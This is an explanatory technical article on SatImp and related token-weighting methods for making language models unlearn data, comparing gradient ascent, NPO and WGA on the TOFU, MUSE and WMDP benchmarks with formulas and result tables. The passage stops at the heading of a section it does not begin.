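# SatImp: weighting token losses by saturation and importance in language-model unlearning

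## Why unlearning methods weight the loss

SatImp (short for Saturation-Importance) is a method for machine unlearning, which means removing part of what a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed it for large language models in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a loss-reweighting method. The loss is the quantity that training lowers, and loss-reweighting methods multiply the loss on each piece of unwanted text by a weight that sets how strongly that piece affects training. SatImp computes its weights from the probability that the model currently gives to each word.

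People want models to unlearn some of what they memorise. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions social security numbers, text from copyrighted novels, and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It also cites European and Californian privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. The forget set (Yang and colleagues call it the unlearn set) contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the examples on which the model should behave as before. A developer could in principle retrain the model on everything except the forget set, but this usually costs too much for a large model, so researchers fine-tune the existing model instead.

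Researchers disagree about what unlearning should achieve. Zhang and colleagues want the model to behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, call that goal influence removal and instead pursue full removal, which means erasing the targeted knowledge as far as possible. The two goals differ when a model could guess an answer without having seen the forget set. For example, a model that has never heard of a certain novelist may still give "historical fiction" a fair probability as the novelist's genre. Influence removal leaves that probability unchanged, while full removal lowers it too.

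### Gradient ascent and over-forgetting

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Write p for the probability that the current model gives to the correct next token, and P for the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of the p's of its tokens. Ordinary training lowers −log P. Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest unlearning method, flips the sign:

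GA: minimise the average of log P over the forget set.

Gradient ascent (GA) is based on the idea that if training added knowledge by lowering the loss, raising the loss should roughly remove it. It does, but GA also tends to severely damage the model. This is called over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge or ability that the developer meant to keep.

One problem with gradient ascent (GA) is that it has no natural stopping point. The ordinary loss, −log p, reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the correct token a probability p of 1. GA instead minimizes log p, which has no lower bound. Halving p lowers log p by 0.69 whether p goes from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.0001 to 0.00005, although the second change makes no practical difference to what the model writes.

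The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, has the same defect. Wang and colleagues write the gradient of log p as (1/p) · ∇p and attribute the excess to the factor 1/p, which grows as a token is forgotten. Zhang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the model's raw scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The derivative of log p with respect to the correct token's own score is 1 − p. This is 0.1 at p = 0.9, when the token is still likely, but 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as p falls further. GA therefore pushes the scores of already forgotten tokens hardest, and because all tokens share the same parameters, these updates also change the model's predictions for other tokens.

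Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple case, logistic regression on examples that barely overlap. Under GA, the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps. In language models they observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which usefulness drops quickly towards zero and the output turns to gibberish. When they had a model forget 1% of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, GA's forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. One could stop early, but they found that the best time to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

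The usual remedy is to add a term for the retain set. This gives gradient difference (GD):

GD: minimise (average of log P over the forget set) − λ · (average of log P over the retain set).

λ sets the weight of the retain term. GD helps, but the forget term still has no lower bound, so the sum can keep falling while the retain term gets worse. Yang and colleagues add that extreme gradients from the forget term can outweigh those from the retain term. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GD to make a Llama-2-7B model forget 5% of their invented authors. The damage to its other knowledge was worst for material close to the forget set. Answers about the remaining invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors suffered less, and answers about general world facts hardly changed.

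Wang and colleagues measured such side effects with the G-effect, the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the ordinary loss on some set of data. A negative value means the next unlearning step will make the model worse on that data, which is desirable on the forget set and harmful elsewhere. For GA on the 5% task, the G-effect fell to about −350,000 on the forget set and followed a similar curve at a similar scale on the data to be kept. This is evidence for limiting GA itself, since adding a retain term does not remove the source of the damage.

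### One weight per answer, or one per token

Reweighting changes the forget term directly. In its coarser form, each example gets one weight w:

minimise the average of w · log P over the forget set.

Because log P is the sum of log p over the answer's tokens, each token can also have a weight of its own:

minimise the average, over the forget set, of the sum of w · log p over the tokens of each answer.

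If every token in an answer has the same weight, the second formula reduces to the first. Both formulas are GA when all weights equal 1.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, belongs to the coarser kind, although its loss contains no visible weight. They started from direct preference optimization, a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answer and treated every answer in the forget set as rejected. With P_ref for the probability of the answer under the original model, the result is:

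NPO: minimise the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (P / P_ref)^β) over the forget set.

The weight appears on differentiation. The gradient of this loss on one example is w · ∇log P, with

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P_ref^β).

GA's gradient on the same example is ∇log P, so NPO is GA with an implicit weight on each answer. At the start, P equals P_ref and the weight is 1, so the first step is identical to GA's. As P falls, the weight shrinks towards zero, until the example has almost no effect on training. The NPO loss also has a lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues proved that in the logistic-regression setting the distance from the starting model grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

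The constant β controls how quickly an example's weight falls as its answer becomes less likely. Suppose an answer has become a thousand times less likely than it was. With β = 1 its weight is about 0.002, and with β = 0.1, which Yang and colleagues adopt as the NPO paper's recommendation, it is still about 0.67. The higher weight can be reasonable because P is a product over tokens, so a thousandfold drop can mean that each of ten tokens has become half as likely. As β approaches zero, every weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes GA.

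A single weight per answer applies equally to every token in it, regardless of whether the model has already forgotten that token or needs to forget it. For example, one TOFU answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." To someone who already has the question, only the last two words reveal the information to be forgotten. The rest is ordinary English that the model should still produce. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call the two kinds of token forget-specific and structural, and argue that unlearning the structural ones adds nothing to the forgetting and risks damaging general language ability.

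Wang and colleagues therefore moved the weighting down to tokens. They tried NPO's formula with token probabilities in place of answer probabilities, and they also proposed something simpler, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives each token the weight

w = p^β.

WGA weights each token's loss by p^β, where p is the probability the current model gives the token (Wang and colleagues write the exponent as α). With β = 1, and with the weight held fixed while differentiating, p cancels the factor 1/p in the gradient of log p and leaves ∇p. With larger exponents, a token's weight falls faster as p decreases. Wang and colleagues used an exponent of 5 for the smaller forget sets and 7 for the 10% set. At an exponent of 5, a token with p = 0.9 has weight 0.59, one with p = 0.5 has weight 0.03, and one with p = 0.1 has weight 0.00001. WGA needs no reference model because it uses only the current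 model's predictions.

Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as a form of early stopping, applied here token by token. They still recommend a retain term, because even the better objectives they studied somewhat reduced performance on the data to be kept, and small reductions add up over many steps. WGA is also limited by its formula, which gives a large weight to any token with a high probability p. That probability can be high because the model retains the information to be unlearned, or only because the token is predictable from ordinary English. After "predominantly writes in the genre", for example, the word "of" is nearly certain even if the model retains nothing about Carmen Montenegro, so WGA gives it a large weight.

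### The benchmarks

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks for language-model unlearning. Yang and colleagues tested SatImp on all three.

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, 20 per author. GPT-4 wrote the biographies for the benchmark, so no model learned about these authors in its original training. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the whole set, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of it (2, 10 or 20 authors). Because the authors are fictional, researchers know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from, and they can train a comparison model that never saw the forget set.

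WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge that an off-the-shelf model already has, rather than invented material, through multiple-choice questions on biology, cyber-security and chemistry. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, checks general ability. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Ideally, unlearning brings the WMDP score close to that level and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. If both scores fall to 25%, the method has ruined the model.

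MUSE uses real prose, with BBC news articles in one part and the Harry Potter books in the other. Yang and colleagues report four of its six measures. Verbatim memorization compares the model's continuation of a passage with the true one, and knowledge memorization scores its answers to questions about the text. Utility preservation is the knowledge memorization score on the retain set. Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data, using a membership test that tries to separate forget-set text from similar text the model never saw. It is the test's AUC (where 0.5 is chance) on the unlearned model minus its AUC on a retrained model, divided by the retrained model's AUC. If the two AUCs are 0.6 and 0.5, privacy leakage is 0.2. The ideal is zero, and both too little and too much unlearning move the score away from it.

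### Extraction strength and TOFU's own scores

On TOFU, Yang and colleagues rely mainly on extraction strength (ES). To compute it, one gives the model the question and the first k tokens of the true answer, lets it continue with its most probable token at each step, and looks for the smallest k at which it reproduces the rest exactly. For an answer of T tokens,

ES = 1 − k/T.

If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to complete the other seven, its ES is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. ES is 1 if the model recites the whole answer from the question alone, and 0 if it cannot finish the answer from any incomplete prefix. A good unlearned model has low ES on the forget set and high ES on the retain set.

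Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, adapted this score from earlier work on memorisation and compared it with four others, including perplexity and word overlap. They attacked unlearned models in several ways, such as using jailbreak prompts or retraining the models a little on the forgotten data, and checked whether each score after an attack still tracked the score before it. ES did so best overall. Four of the six researchers, including Puning Yang, later wrote the SatImp paper, so the main metric for evaluating SatImp comes largely from the people who developed the method.

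ES is strict because the rest of the answer must match exactly, so the score depends only on the position of the last token that the model gets wrong. Yüce and colleagues point out that a model that reproduces every token except the final one scores 0, the same as a model that has forgotten everything. They conclude that a low ES on the forget set does not prove that the model has forgotten it.

One of TOFU's two scores, model utility, measures how well the model keeps what it should. It combines three measures: the probability of the right answer, the word overlap with it, and how likely it is compared with wrong answers. Each is computed on three sets of questions, about retained fictional authors, real authors and world facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers so that one very low number pulls the score down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have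 an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. For every question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute each model's truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, all adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two models' distributions of these ratios. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

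Yang and colleagues report forget quality but consider it poorly suited to language models because it only measures whether a model differs from the retrained one. They cite other studies in which models with low forget quality had unlearned very well. They are partly right, given how the test is built. A model that makes the right answer less likely than a model that never learned it would can fail as badly as one that has forgotten nothing, and the p-value does not distinguish the two cases. This is a serious defect if the goal is full removal, but it is intended if the goal is influence removal, because a model that suppresses the right answer still differs from one that never had the knowledge. MUSE's privacy score penalises over-unlearning for the same reason. In the paper that introduced WGA, Wang and colleagues found this conflict on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, where NPO had the better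 forget quality and WGA had the better ES on both the forget and retain sets. They preferred WGA for practical use, but left open which goal suits language models better.

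## Saturation and importance as two criteria for weighting tokens

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) weights a token only by how likely it still is. Yang and colleagues separate this from the token's importance. Their saturation criterion gives more weight to tokens the model has forgotten less so far, and their importance criterion gives more weight to tokens that carry the content to be forgotten. They built one weight for each criterion, tested the two separately, and then multiplied them.

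### Importance from hand labels

Important tokens are hard to identify automatically, so Yang and colleagues labelled each token in the TOFU answers by hand as important or unimportant. Four team members reviewed each item, and a label stood if at least half of them agreed, so even a two-two split was enough.

One of the paper's examples is a question about where Hina Ameen, an invented author, studied geology. The answer is that she took her first degree at the University of Karachi and her later degrees at Cambridge. Without "Karachi" and "Cambridge", the answer would contain almost no information, whereas a verb such as "completed" could appear in anyone's biography.

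The importance weight is

w = 1 − p0 for a key token, and w = p0 for any other token.

Here p0 is a constant that the developer chooses, normally below 0.5. (Yang and colleagues write it as p, but it is unrelated to the model's probability p.) Their default of 0.3 gives key tokens a weight of 0.7 and other tokens a weight of 0.3. At p0 = 0.5 all tokens count equally, and at p0 = 0 only the key tokens count.

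These weights stay fixed during training, so they don't stop gradient ascent (GA) from further lowering the probability of tokens that the model has already forgotten. When Yang and colleagues used them with GA and no retain term on the 5% and 10% tasks, extraction strength (ES) on the retain set fell below 0.03 for every value of p0 they tried.

The labels do help retention when there is a retain term. With gradient difference (GD) on the 1% task, Llama-2-7B had a retain ES of 0.5278 and a forget ES of 0.1383 under equal weights. With all the weight on key tokens, retain ES rose to 0.6205 and forget ES barely changed, at 0.1358. Putting all the weight on the *unimportant* tokens gave a slightly better forget ES of 0.1237. ES requires an exact match, so a model that can no longer produce "completed" may score as low as one that can no longer produce "Cambridge". Forget ES is therefore a poor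 guide to whether the model forgot the right words.

### Saturation from the current probability

The saturation weight needs no labels:

w = p / (p + τ).

Here τ is a positive constant, which Yang and colleagues set to 1. They adapted the formula from research on membership inference, which MUSE uses to measure privacy leakage. With τ = 1, a token's weight is 0.47 at p = 0.9, 0.33 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.01.

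If the weight is held fixed during differentiation, the factor 1/p in GA's gradient becomes 1/(p + τ). When τ = 1, this factor is always between 0.5 and 1, so the weight behaves much like WGA's weight with an exponent of 1.

### Comparing and combining the two weights

Yang and colleagues compared both weights and their product on the 1% task, using GA without a retain term. They tested Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The table also includes their results for plain GA.

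| Weight | Llama-2-7B, retain ES | Llama-2-7B, forget ES | Phi-1.5, retain ES | Phi-1.5, forget ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GA) | 0.3957 | 0.0583 | 0.1823 | 0.0369 |
| Importance | 0.4082 | 0.0918 | 0.1655 | 0.0451 |
| Saturation | 0.3863 | 0.0565 | 0.1277 | 0.0057 |
| Product | 0.4282 | 0.0649 | 0.1711 | 0.0328 |

Yang and colleagues write that saturation is better at retention and importance at removal, but in the table, importance retains more and saturation removes more on both models. On Llama-2-7B, the saturation weight's scores are close to those of plain GA. On Phi-1.5, all three weights retained less than plain GA did.

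They also write that combining the two criteria brings further improvements. The product does have the highest retain ES of the three weights on both models, but its forget ES lies between those of its two components. They also used p0 = 0.4 for the product and 0.3 for importance alone, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Their appendix reports importance alone at p0 = 0.4, with retain and forget scores of 0.3863 and 0.0550 on Llama-2-7B and 0.1757 and 0.0362 on Phi-1.5. Compared with these scores, the product retains more but removes less on Llama-2-7B, while on Phi-1.5 it retains slightly less and removes slightly more. This is thin evidence for multiplying the two criteria, though the idea does better in later work.

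### From labels to probabilities

Few developers would label every token of a forget set by hand, so Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute. Throughout training, they ranked the tokens of each answer by the model's probability and recorded where the labelled key tokens fell. Key tokens appeared more often towards the low-probability end. The saturation formula, however, always gives low-probability tokens smaller weights.

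They therefore replaced both weights with simpler functions of p:

SimSat: w = p^β

SimImp: w = (1 − p)^β

SimSat (simple saturation) has the same form as WGA. SimImp (simple importance) gives large weights to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability p. In both, β controls how sharply the weight varies with p.

SimImp is the weak point, because low probability only correlates with importance. A model may give "proceeded" a low probability just because "went on" would have fit equally well. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, measured how well 1 − p identifies the key tokens that Yang and colleagues had labelled. A randomly chosen key token scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 66% of the time (an AUC of 0.66), compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that the model predicted some key tokens with high confidence, so these tokens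 received little weight.

That is an especially serious problem for unlearning because the starting model has memorised the forget set. Koh and colleagues found that a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on all of TOFU gave the key tokens of the 10% forget set an average probability of 0.957. At β = 1, SimImp gives a token with that probability a weight of only 0.043. The weight then grows as the model forgets the token, which is the opposite of what happens under saturation weighting. A hand label has neither problem, since "Cambridge" stays labelled important whatever the model predicts.

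The gap appears in the results for Llama-2-7B with GD on the 1% task. SimImp with β = 5 reached a retain ES of 0.7290, but its forget ES was 0.5579, so the model could still reproduce much of what it was meant to forget. Putting all the weight on hand-labelled tokens gave a retain ES of 0.6205 and a forget ES of 0.1358. SimImp still forgot less when the two methods had similar retain scores. With β = 3, its retain ES was 0.6531, but its forget ES was 0.4202, about three times that of the labelled run.

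SimSat did much better in the same setting, with 0.7603 and 0.0545 at β = 1. Results like this are stronger evidence than the table above that saturation matters more than importance. But they only show that saturation beats the proxy for importance, which is clearly worse than the labels it replaced.

The simplification also loses the information that hand labels add to p. SimSat and SimImp are both functions of p, and they rank an answer's tokens in exactly opposite orders. Yüce and colleagues tested both as detectors of key tokens, using labels from a different research group. SimImp had an AUC of about 0.67 and SimSat about 0.33, which sum to 1 because the rankings are opposite.

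### The disagreement over NPO

Yang and colleagues used the same analysis to classify earlier methods. They plotted the weights of negative preference optimization (NPO), and of SimNPO, a variant without a reference model, against the loss on each token. Both methods gave larger weights to more likely text, so Yang and colleagues classified both as saturation methods. They say this contradicts the view, which they attribute to Wang and colleagues, that NPO concentrates on key tokens.

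Wang and colleagues asked whether NPO's weights do anything beyond the early stopping that WGA provides. They compared each example's weight with the effect that unlearning it would have on the data to be kept. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples whose unlearning did little harm to that data. However, these examples also contributed less to forgetting, and some harmful examples still received substantial weights.

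Both findings can be true. NPO's falling weights are saturation by definition, and the answers that keep a high weight may also be safer to unlearn. NPO is still not an importance method in the sense of the hand labels, because it gives every token in an answer the same weight and so cannot weight "Cambridge" above "completed".

### Other estimates of importance

Other researchers have estimated importance from something other than p. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares two assistant models, for instance one trained on all the data and one on the retain set alone, and unlearns only the tokens on which their predictions differ by more than a threshold. This targets the right quantity, but it requires training the assistants. Methods based on auxiliary models also worked less well than one might expect. In tests by Yüce and colleagues, they had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.63, below that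 of 1 − p.

Three papers from 2026 do without assistant models. Koh and colleagues use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −(sum of q · log q over the vocabulary),

where q is the probability of each candidate token. They divide each token's entropy by the average for its answer and use the result as the weight. Entropy can separate tokens that look identical to SimImp. Suppose the correct token has p = 0.5. If a single rival holds the other half, the entropy is 0.69, and if a thousand rivals share it equally, the entropy is 4.15. The idea is that a function word has few plausible alternatives, while a name or a profession has many.

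Koh and colleagues measured the average probability of key tokens after unlearning and compared it with that of a model retrained without the forget set. Across the three TOFU tasks on Llama-3.2-1B, their method differed from the retrained model by 3.3% on average. SatImp differed by 18.0%, the same as WGA, so adding the importance factor to saturation did not help on this measure.

Entropy's advantage in detecting key tokens is less certain. Koh and colleagues report an AUC for entropy at least 0.06 above every alternative, but Yüce and colleagues, using different labels, found entropy and 1 − p about equal. Entropy also shares a weakness with SimImp. Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Unlearning What Matters* that a model may predict a deeply memorised fact with low entropy.

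Wu and Zhou therefore rely mainly on attribution, which measures how much a prediction depends on part of the input. They mask all the nouns in a TOFU question and record how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. Without the nouns that identify the author, "Historical Fiction" should become much less likely, while "of" should stay about as likely as before. Attribution works well for confident predictions, but it should also score highly an author's name that the answer merely copies from the question. The final score is 70% attribution and 30% entropy, both rescaled to a common range.

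The simplest version of Wu and Zhou's method unlearns only the top-scoring 20% of tokens. On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B, this raised GA's retain ES from 0.4179 to 0.6300 and lowered its forget ES from 0.1632 to 0.0715. WGA improved less, with retain ES rising from 0.6418 to 0.6791 and forget ES falling from 0.1255 to 0.0949. Wu and Zhou cite Yang and colleagues but do not test SatImp.

Yüce and colleagues turn their distinction between forget-specific and structural tokens into a test: a token is forget-specific if the model can forget it and still do well on the retain set. Formally, a token's retain conflict is

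κ = the minimum, over all possible models, of (retain loss − its lowest possible value) + (forget loss on the token − its lowest possible value).

A model can stop predicting "Historical Fiction" after a question about Carmen Montenegro with little effect on its performance elsewhere, so κ is small. κ is large for "of" in ordinary sentences because the model would do worse on the retain set if it stopped predicting that word.

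Computing κ directly would take a full training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues train a small linear scorer that assigns each token a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's internal state at that token. They alternate between updating the scorer and updating the model, and a penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen budget. They prove that an idealised version, which selects a fixed number of tokens, finds exactly the right ones if that number is correct and the two kinds of token separate cleanly by retain conflict. Natural language may satisfy the second condition only roughly. In practice, the scorer had an AUC of 0.75, the highest among the methods they compared.

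Another experiment tested the two criteria separately and together, on the 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B. A judge model graded the answers, and the score is the percentage of forget-set performance removed minus the percentage of retain-set performance lost. Key-token labels with plain GA scored 39.5, saturation without any labels scored 41.5, and the two combined scored 86.2. This result supports the claim that the criteria complement each other much more strongly than the original comparison of hand-labelled weights did.

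SatImp, which has to infer importance from p, scored 60.7 in the same setting, and the method of Yüce and colleagues scored 78.1. Their method also uses the learned token scores to adjust the exponent in the saturation weight, so better token scores do not explain the whole difference. With the ordinary saturation weight, their method scored only 58.5, slightly below SatImp, even though the learned scores identified key tokens more accurately.

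## The SatImp formula and the choices behind it

Before choosing a formula, Yang and colleagues used SimSat and SimImp, the weights p^β and (1 − p)^β, to test how sharply weights should vary, whether selecting tokens works as well as weighting them, and whether each token needs its own weight. The scores below are for Llama-2-7B with gradient difference (GD) unless stated otherwise. Each pair gives retain extraction strength (ES), then forget ES. Before unlearning, the model scores 0.8529/0.8550 on the 1% task.

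### How sharply the weights should vary

When β is close to zero, every weight is close to 1 and the method is almost plain GD. A larger β concentrates the weight on the likeliest tokens under SimSat and on the least likely tokens under SimImp. These are the results on the 1% task:

| β | SimSat, retain ES | SimSat, forget ES | SimImp, retain ES | SimImp, forget ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4396 | 0.0603 | 0.4401 | 0.0752 |
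| 0.7 | 0.7242 | 0.0405 | 0.4671 | 0.1905 |
| 1 | 0.7603 | 0.0545 | 0.5113 | 0.2224 |
| 2 | 0.8049 | 0.0681 | 0.5304 | 0.3104 |
| 5 | 0.8227 | 0.0970 | 0.7290 | 0.5579 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that weights that are too uniform damage retention, while weights that are too sharp leave the unlearning incomplete. For SimSat, a larger β improved both scores up to around β = 0.7, where the trade-off begins.

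However, raising β in this experiment changes the overall size of the weights as well as their shape. Because p and 1 − p are never above 1, a higher β makes every weight smaller, which weakens the whole forget term. The effect is extreme for SimImp, where a memorised token with p = 0.957 has a weight of about 0.00000015 at β = 5. The 1% task also allows only about a dozen updates, since it has 40 question-answer pairs and runs for five epochs in batches of 16. SimImp may have forgotten so little partly because its forget term was too weak to have much effect in so few updates.

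The 5% task, which has five times as many updates, fits this explanation. There, SimImp with β = 5 scored 0.3864/0.0000, forgetting the whole forget set and much of the retain set, while SimSat with the same β scored 0.6724/0.0131. SimImp's weights grow as the model forgets, so nothing slows the forgetting once it starts.

### Weighting tokens or selecting them

Some researchers had questioned whether loss weights reliably affect large networks, so Yang and colleagues also tried hard selection, which gives some tokens in each answer a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. TopK, the hard version of SimImp, selects the tokens with the lowest probability (and so the highest loss), up to a chosen fraction. BottomK, the hard version of SimSat, selects those with the highest probability. Random selection serves as a control.

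Training on the most likely half of the tokens caused no forgetting, with scores of 0.8407/0.8711 on the 1% task. Training on the least likely half gave 0.4473/0.0615, almost the same as the scores from nearly uniform weights at β = 0.01. Both results make sense if the most likely tokens contribute very little to the gradient. Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the model's raw score for a token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p, which is only 0.001 when p = 0.999.

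The retain term also matters here. Without it, training on the most likely half of the tokens gave 0.5860/0.0168, better on both metrics than plain GA's 0.3957/0.0583. Training on the near-certain tokens was therefore enough to make the model forget, but their gradients were too small to outweigh the retain loss when it was included.

Yang and colleagues conclude that soft weights work better than hard selection. In a direct comparison that supports them, BottomK on 90% of the tokens and SimSat with β = 1 had the same retain ES of 0.7603, but forget ES was 0.1674 for BottomK and 0.0545 for SimSat. The random control is harder to interpret. As its stated fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.9, retain ES rose from 0.4968 to 0.7544 and forget ES from 0.0638 to 0.3187. But selecting nearly all tokens should give nearly the same result as plain GD, so the stated fraction may be the share of tokens left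 out.

These experiments only cover selection by p. In Wu and Zhou's tests, selecting the top 20% of tokens by attribution and entropy did help GA and WGA. They acknowledge that selection also changes the size of the gradient, and say they intend this because it strengthens the signal from each selected token.

BottomK's one practical benefit was smoother training, which let Yang and colleagues distinguish three phases. The model first forgets the target data, then recovers some of the knowledge it should keep, and finally loses that knowledge too. They recommend stopping training in the second phase.

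### One weight per token, example or batch

Yang and colleagues compared weights at four levels of detail. Token weighting gives each token its own weight, while example weighting gives each answer a single weight. Group weighting ranks an answer's tokens by weight, divides them into groups and gives each token its group's average. Batch weighting averages the example weights over a batch.

On the 5% task, SimSat with β = 0.7 scored 0.6360/0.0000 with token weights, 0.5293/0.0001 with group weights, 0.5529/0.1476 with example weights and 0.4416/0.1354 with batch weights. Token weights were best on both measures. On the 10% task, token weights led to far more forgetting but less retention than example weights (0.6600/0.0012 against 0.7276/0.1831). These results support token weights more strongly for forgetting than for retention.

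Token weights also depend more on the retain term than example weights do. Without it, token weights reduced both scores to zero on the 5% task, while example weights left them at 0.1834 and 0.1198. Yang and colleagues call this over-forgetting a common disadvantage of token-wise methods, and SatImp has it too.

### The formula and its peak

SatImp uses soft weights, one per token, and multiplies SimSat by SimImp with a separate exponent for each:

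w = p^β1 · (1 − p)^β2.

The weight is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1, with a single peak in between. To find the peak, take the logarithm,

log w = β1 · log p + β2 · log(1 − p),

and set its derivative, β1/p − β2/(1 − p), to zero. This gives

p = β1 / (β1 + β2).

A larger β1 moves the peak towards likely tokens (saturation), and a larger β2 moves it towards unlikely ones (importance). For their main TOFU comparison, Yang and colleagues set β1 = 5 and β2 = 1, which puts the peak at p = 5/6, or about 0.833. Koh and colleagues give the same figure.

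Yang and colleagues describe SatImp as emphasising tokens with a middling loss. The weight peaks at only 0.067, where the loss, −log p, is 0.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A token with even odds has a loss of 0.69 nats, so a "middling" token is one that the model still predicts quite confidently.

The exponents therefore set both the position of the peak and the overall strength of the forget term. The sample command in Yang and colleagues' code repository uses 0.3 for both exponents, which puts the peak at p = 0.5 with a weight of 0.66. A token that the model has nearly forgotten, with p = 0.01, still has a weight of 0.25, compared with about 10⁻¹⁰ when the exponents are 5 and 1.

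Like SimImp, SatImp depends only on p, so it separates key tokens from structural ones imperfectly. When Koh and colleagues plotted SatImp's weights, structural tokens clustered near zero, while key tokens were more spread out but overlapped with them. In an example from Yüce and colleagues, SatImp gave substantial weight to both kinds of token.

### The push on memorised tokens

How hard training pushes on a token depends on both its weight w and its probability p. With the weight held fixed, the derivative of w · log p with respect to the correct token's raw score is w · (1 − p). The table compares this derivative, labeled "push", for GA, WGA with β = 2 (the exponent Yang and colleagues state for WGA), and SatImp with exponents of 5 and 1.

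| p | GA push | WGA weight | WGA push | SatImp weight | SatImp push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0095 | 0.000095 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.0059 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.0078 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |

WGA and SatImp both use weights that correct GA's excessive push on forgotten tokens. But at p = 0.99, SatImp pushes about 100 times less than WGA, because the factor 1 − p appears in both its weight and the derivative. SatImp should therefore unlearn a strongly memorised token slowly at first. The push grows as p falls to about 0.71, then weakens as p falls further.

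SatImp's push is also weaker than WGA's, by a factor of at least nine at every value of p, so with the same λ the retain loss has much more influence under SatImp. Yang and colleagues set λ = 1 for WGA but do not state a value for SatImp, which makes this balance hard to reproduce.

All of this follows from the formula for a single token and is not a finding of the SatImp paper. Some of the paper's results, however, suggest that the scale of the weights matters. In the hand-label experiment on the 1% task, p0 = 0.5 gives every token a weight of 0.5, which halves the forget loss. Without a retain term, this made almost no difference (0.3912/0.0565, against 0.3957/0.0583 for plain GA). With a retain term, the scores rose from 0.4824/0.0941 to 0.5278/0.1383, so the model retained more and forgot less. We would expect this pattern if training used an optimiser such as Adam, which largely cancels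 the overall size of the gradient but not the balance between two loss terms.

The slow start did not weaken forgetting in Yang and colleagues' own tests, though. SimSat with β = 5 is SatImp without the factor 1 − p, so comparing the two shows what that factor adds:

| Task | SimSat (β = 5), retain ES | SimSat (β = 5), forget ES | SatImp, retain ES | SatImp, forget ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8227 | 0.0970 | 0.8034 | 0.0579 |
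| 5% | 0.6724 | 0.0131 | 0.6884 | 0.0027 |
| 10% | 0.6247 | 0.0253 | 0.6669 | 0.0148 |

SatImp forgot more on all three tasks and retained more on two. On the smaller Phi-1.5, it forgot more but retained slightly less on each task. Tokens share parameters, so updates driven by less certain tokens may also have weakened the memorised ones, and a single wrong token late in an answer is enough to lower ES. A different λ could also explain part of the gap. Still, these results are better evidence for the importance factor than SimImp's poor results when used alone. The slow start may matter more in other settings, since SatImp forgot too little in some later tests.

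### Why the weight must stay constant in the gradient

The weight depends on p, and p depends on the model's parameters. Software that computes gradients automatically will therefore differentiate the weight too, unless the programmer tells it to treat the weight as a constant. Without that instruction, training minimises

p^5 · (1 − p) · log p.

This function is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, with its minimum at about p = 0.69. Training would lower a memorised token's probability only to 0.69, and would push it back up if it fell further. WGA has the same problem because p^β · log p has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), which is 0.61 for β = 2.

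With the weight held constant, the gradient is p^4 · (1 − p) · ∇p. This is exactly the gradient of

p^5/5 − p^6/6,

which falls steadily from 1/30 at p = 1 to zero at p = 0. Training now always pushes the token's probability down, and the quantity it effectively minimises has a lower bound, unlike GA's log p.

Koh and colleagues make this explicit by writing the weights of WGA and SatImp with a "stop-gradient" copy of the parameters, which has the same values but which the software treats as constant. Yang and colleagues write the weight with the ordinary parameters and do not say whether it is held constant. Their results suggest that their code holds it constant. A token with p = 0.69 is always the model's most likely token, so a model whose tokens settled there would still reproduce the answers, and forget ES would stay high instead of falling to 0.0579.

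### One training step

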